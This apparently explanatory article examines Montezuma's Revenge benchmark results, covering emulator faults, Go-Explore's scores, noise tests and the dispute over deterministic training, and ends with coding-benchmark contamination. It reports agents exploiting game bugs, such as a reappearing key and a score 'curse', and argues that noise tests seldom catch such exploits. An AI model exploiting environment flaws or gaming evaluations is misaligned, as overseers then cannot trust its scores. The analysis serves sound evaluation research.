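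The fault lies in ALE, since the game's counter works the same way on any console. This fault also affects training. An agent that receives the full reward would take a penalty of about a million points for picking up one gem too many, and it could learn to stop just before that. If the training method keeps only the sign of each reward, the penalty shrinks to one point and would have little effect on the agent. The agent might then keep playing well while its published score fell to almost zero.

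### Was the human record set without the curse?

Ecoffet and colleagues compare their agents with a human record of 1,219,200 points, which they take from the Atari Compendium's scoreboard. The site has an entry on the curse, so its editors evidently knew about the trick. That makes a rule against it plausible, but they don't say in the entry whether a score earned that way would count as a record.

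A player could reach the record of 1,219,200 points without the curse. At the pace of the agent that scored 18 million, it would take about 98 levels and just under two hours, which is possible but would require great skill.

The comparison is also fairly sound whether or not the record-holder used the curse. If they did, the best score by ordinary human play is lower than 1,219,200, and Go-Explore's lead over it is larger than Uber claimed. The agent completed 1,441 levels, so its own score didn't depend on the curse.

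Whether a score is "superhuman" depends on which humans it is compared with. *First return, then explore* gives an average human score of 4,753, while Ecoffet and colleagues cite an expert score of 34,900. The version of Go-Explore without domain knowledge beat both, but its average of 43,763 is less than 4% of the human record.

### The last-life fault and other flaws

Another fault stops an agent on its last life from leaving the treasure room for the next level. The researchers attribute it to ALE's implementation of the game. The 2021 paper refers readers to section 19 of its supplement for this fault, and the preprint describes it under the heading "ALE issues".

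They don't explain the mechanism, but the cause could be ALE's test for the end of a game. ALE infers from the console's memory whether the player has lost, and a test that wrongly classified the change of level as a game over would produce this behaviour. Running the same moment in Stella without ALE would show whether the game program continues to the next level.

For the version of Go-Explore that trains a network while exploring, the researchers ended each episode at the first death. This avoided the fault without making the game easier, since the agent had no spare lives. The agent still averaged 97,728 points.

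Unlike the curse, both ALE faults reduce scores, so a published score can understate how well an agent plays. A reader who looks only for suspiciously high scores would miss this. The two faults also show up only when an agent plays well. No earlier program had come close to a million points, and few had reached the treasure room regularly.

Ecoffet and colleagues also found that reading the game's memory directly can mislead experimenters. When Joe changes rooms, the screen goes black for a few frames, and the game updates his position and the room number at different moments, so the two values briefly contradict each other. A monitoring program that relied on these values could put Joe in the wrong room. Uber's program avoided this by working from the screen.

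### Do noise tests catch exploits?

The agent that used the reappearing key did badly in tests with added noise. Salimans and Chen report that its score fell from 74,500 to an average of 10,000 under sticky actions. When they instead replaced its choice with a random action 1% of the time, holding each random action for four steps, the average was 8,400.

At 15 decisions a second, a 12-minute game contains about 10,800 decisions. If one per cent of them were random, the agent would face about a hundred random actions, or one every seven seconds. Few runs would survive that many in a game where one wrong step off a ledge is fatal. Salimans and Chen report what they call anecdotal evidence that such disturbances also reduce human players' scores, though by less.

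Random "do nothing" actions at the start of the game made little difference. Most games that began with them still scored at least as much as the demonstration, so the agent had learned more than a fixed list of moves.

The fall to 10,000 is evidence that the agent was brittle, but it doesn't show whether the key was legitimate. The key reappears nearly nine minutes into the game. An agent that averages 10,000 points has usually died long before then, so these tests hardly ever reached that moment. The score would have fallen in the same way on a legal route of the same length and difficulty.

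Uber's results show how much the choice of noise can matter. In November 2018, Lehman and colleagues announced average scores of 35,410 without domain knowledge and 469,209 with it, but they had tested only with the random "do nothing" starts. A week later they published results for the same networks under sticky actions, and then trained new networks to handle sticky actions.

| Test | Without domain knowledge | With domain knowledge |
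|---|---|---|
| Random starts, November 2018 | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Same networks, sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| Retrained with sticky actions, December 2018 | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| Both kinds of noise, 2019 paper | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| Both kinds of noise, 2021 paper | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |

(The announcement gives the two numbers in the second row the other way round. That is almost certainly a slip, since the version without domain knowledge had averaged only 35,410 in the easier test.)

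With domain knowledge, the average score fell by 85% when the noise changed. Some of that drop may be due to playing time, because Uber had also let its agents play for longer than usual in November. But training could recover most of the loss, which suggests that the networks had never learned to handle a late button press because nothing had required them to.

Sticky actions would probably disrupt the curse much less than they would disrupt either agent's ordinary play, because triggering the curse only requires moving steadily to the right. Sticky actions sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the new one, which makes no difference when both are "right".

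Only the beginning of the push is exposed. When the agent switches to "right", each frame has a 25% chance of repeating whatever it was doing before, so the chance of a delay of at least $n$ frames is

$$0.25^n$$

The chance that sticky actions delay the push for five frames, or a twelfth of a second, is about one in 1,000. They would almost never prevent it unless it has to begin at an exact frame, which nobody has reported.

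Random actions are a tougher test. If the push has to be unbroken and lasts four seconds (an invented figure, as before), the agent makes 60 decisions in that time. With a 1% chance of a random action at each one, it would get through without interruption with probability

$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$$

so the trick would still work more than half the time. Uber's experiments don't test any of this, because the researchers removed the cursed trajectories before they added noise.

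Noise can therefore disrupt tricks that need exact timing, such as the Q\*bert sequence that Machado and colleagues describe, but not tricks that don't. It can just as easily disrupt a difficult jump that the programmer intended. To catch the curse, an experimenter would have to look at what the agent is doing, for example by recording how long it stays in each treasure room.

### The dispute over deterministic training

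On the day Uber announced Go-Explore, Alex Irpan criticised the result in a blog post on two main grounds. Uber had compared its scores with those of an agent tested under sticky actions, which its own networks hadn't faced. More seriously, the search relied on restoring saved states or replaying moves in a deterministic game, and the backward algorithm needed saved states too. Irpan argued that any comparison with agents that always start from the beginning therefore needed a major caveat. Lehman and colleagues replied that many real problems come with a simulator, that a simulator can be made deterministic, and that only the finished agent has to cope with chance. They proposed separate benchmarks for agents that face randomness only in testing and agents that must also face it in training, and accepted that the random-network agent of Burda and colleagues held the record for the second.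 Ecoffet and colleagues state in their 2019 paper that all their claims assume deterministic training is allowed.

Irpan's deeper worry was that a search in a game without randomness may find solutions that no amount of later training can fix. For example, an archer might have two targets, one with a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and the other with a wide one worth 50. Without wind, the search always picks the tiny one. If the archer hit the tiny bullseye 10% of the time and the wide one 90% of the time in a strong wind (the percentages are invented), the tiny one would average 10 points a shot and the wide one 45. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness with the example of a robot that learns to dash across a busy road when there is a bridge nearby. They suggest giving the second phase more varied demonstrations, some of which might use the bridge.

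Later work addressed part of the criticism. Irpan had expected the problem with sticky actions to be easy to fix, and Uber fixed it within about two weeks by retraining. He had also said that a method would deserve attention if it used sticky actions throughout training and couldn't control where each game began. The version of Go-Explore that averaged 97,728 points meets both conditions, because it plays its way back to each cell instead of restoring a saved state. But it used domain knowledge to define the cells, so its score doesn't show how well the method would do on a game its developers knew nothing about.

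Both sides accepted the scores but disagreed about what they measure. Readers can trust Go-Explore's results if they want to know whether a computer can find a way through the fortress. If they are comparing learning methods, they also need to know that the agent Burda and colleagues trained, which averaged 8,152 points, learned without saved states or a predictable game.

### How researchers test agents now

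Sticky actions have since become the usual test on Atari games. In 2021, *First return, then explore* already called random "do nothing" starts deprecated and left work tested only that way out of its main comparison. It also excluded papers that reported only their best score, because one lucky game can score far above an agent's average. But ALE still offers versions of the games without sticky actions, so a score from 2025 or 2026 is hard to interpret unless the paper states the version, the time limit, the number of lives and whether training restored saved states. None of these settings changes the game program, so an agent that reaches the treasure room can still find the curse there.

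Benchmarks for today's AI agents, which write software and do other long computer tasks, have similar problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February that this widely used coding test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores without any gain in skill. Many of the tests OpenAI audited also lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions.
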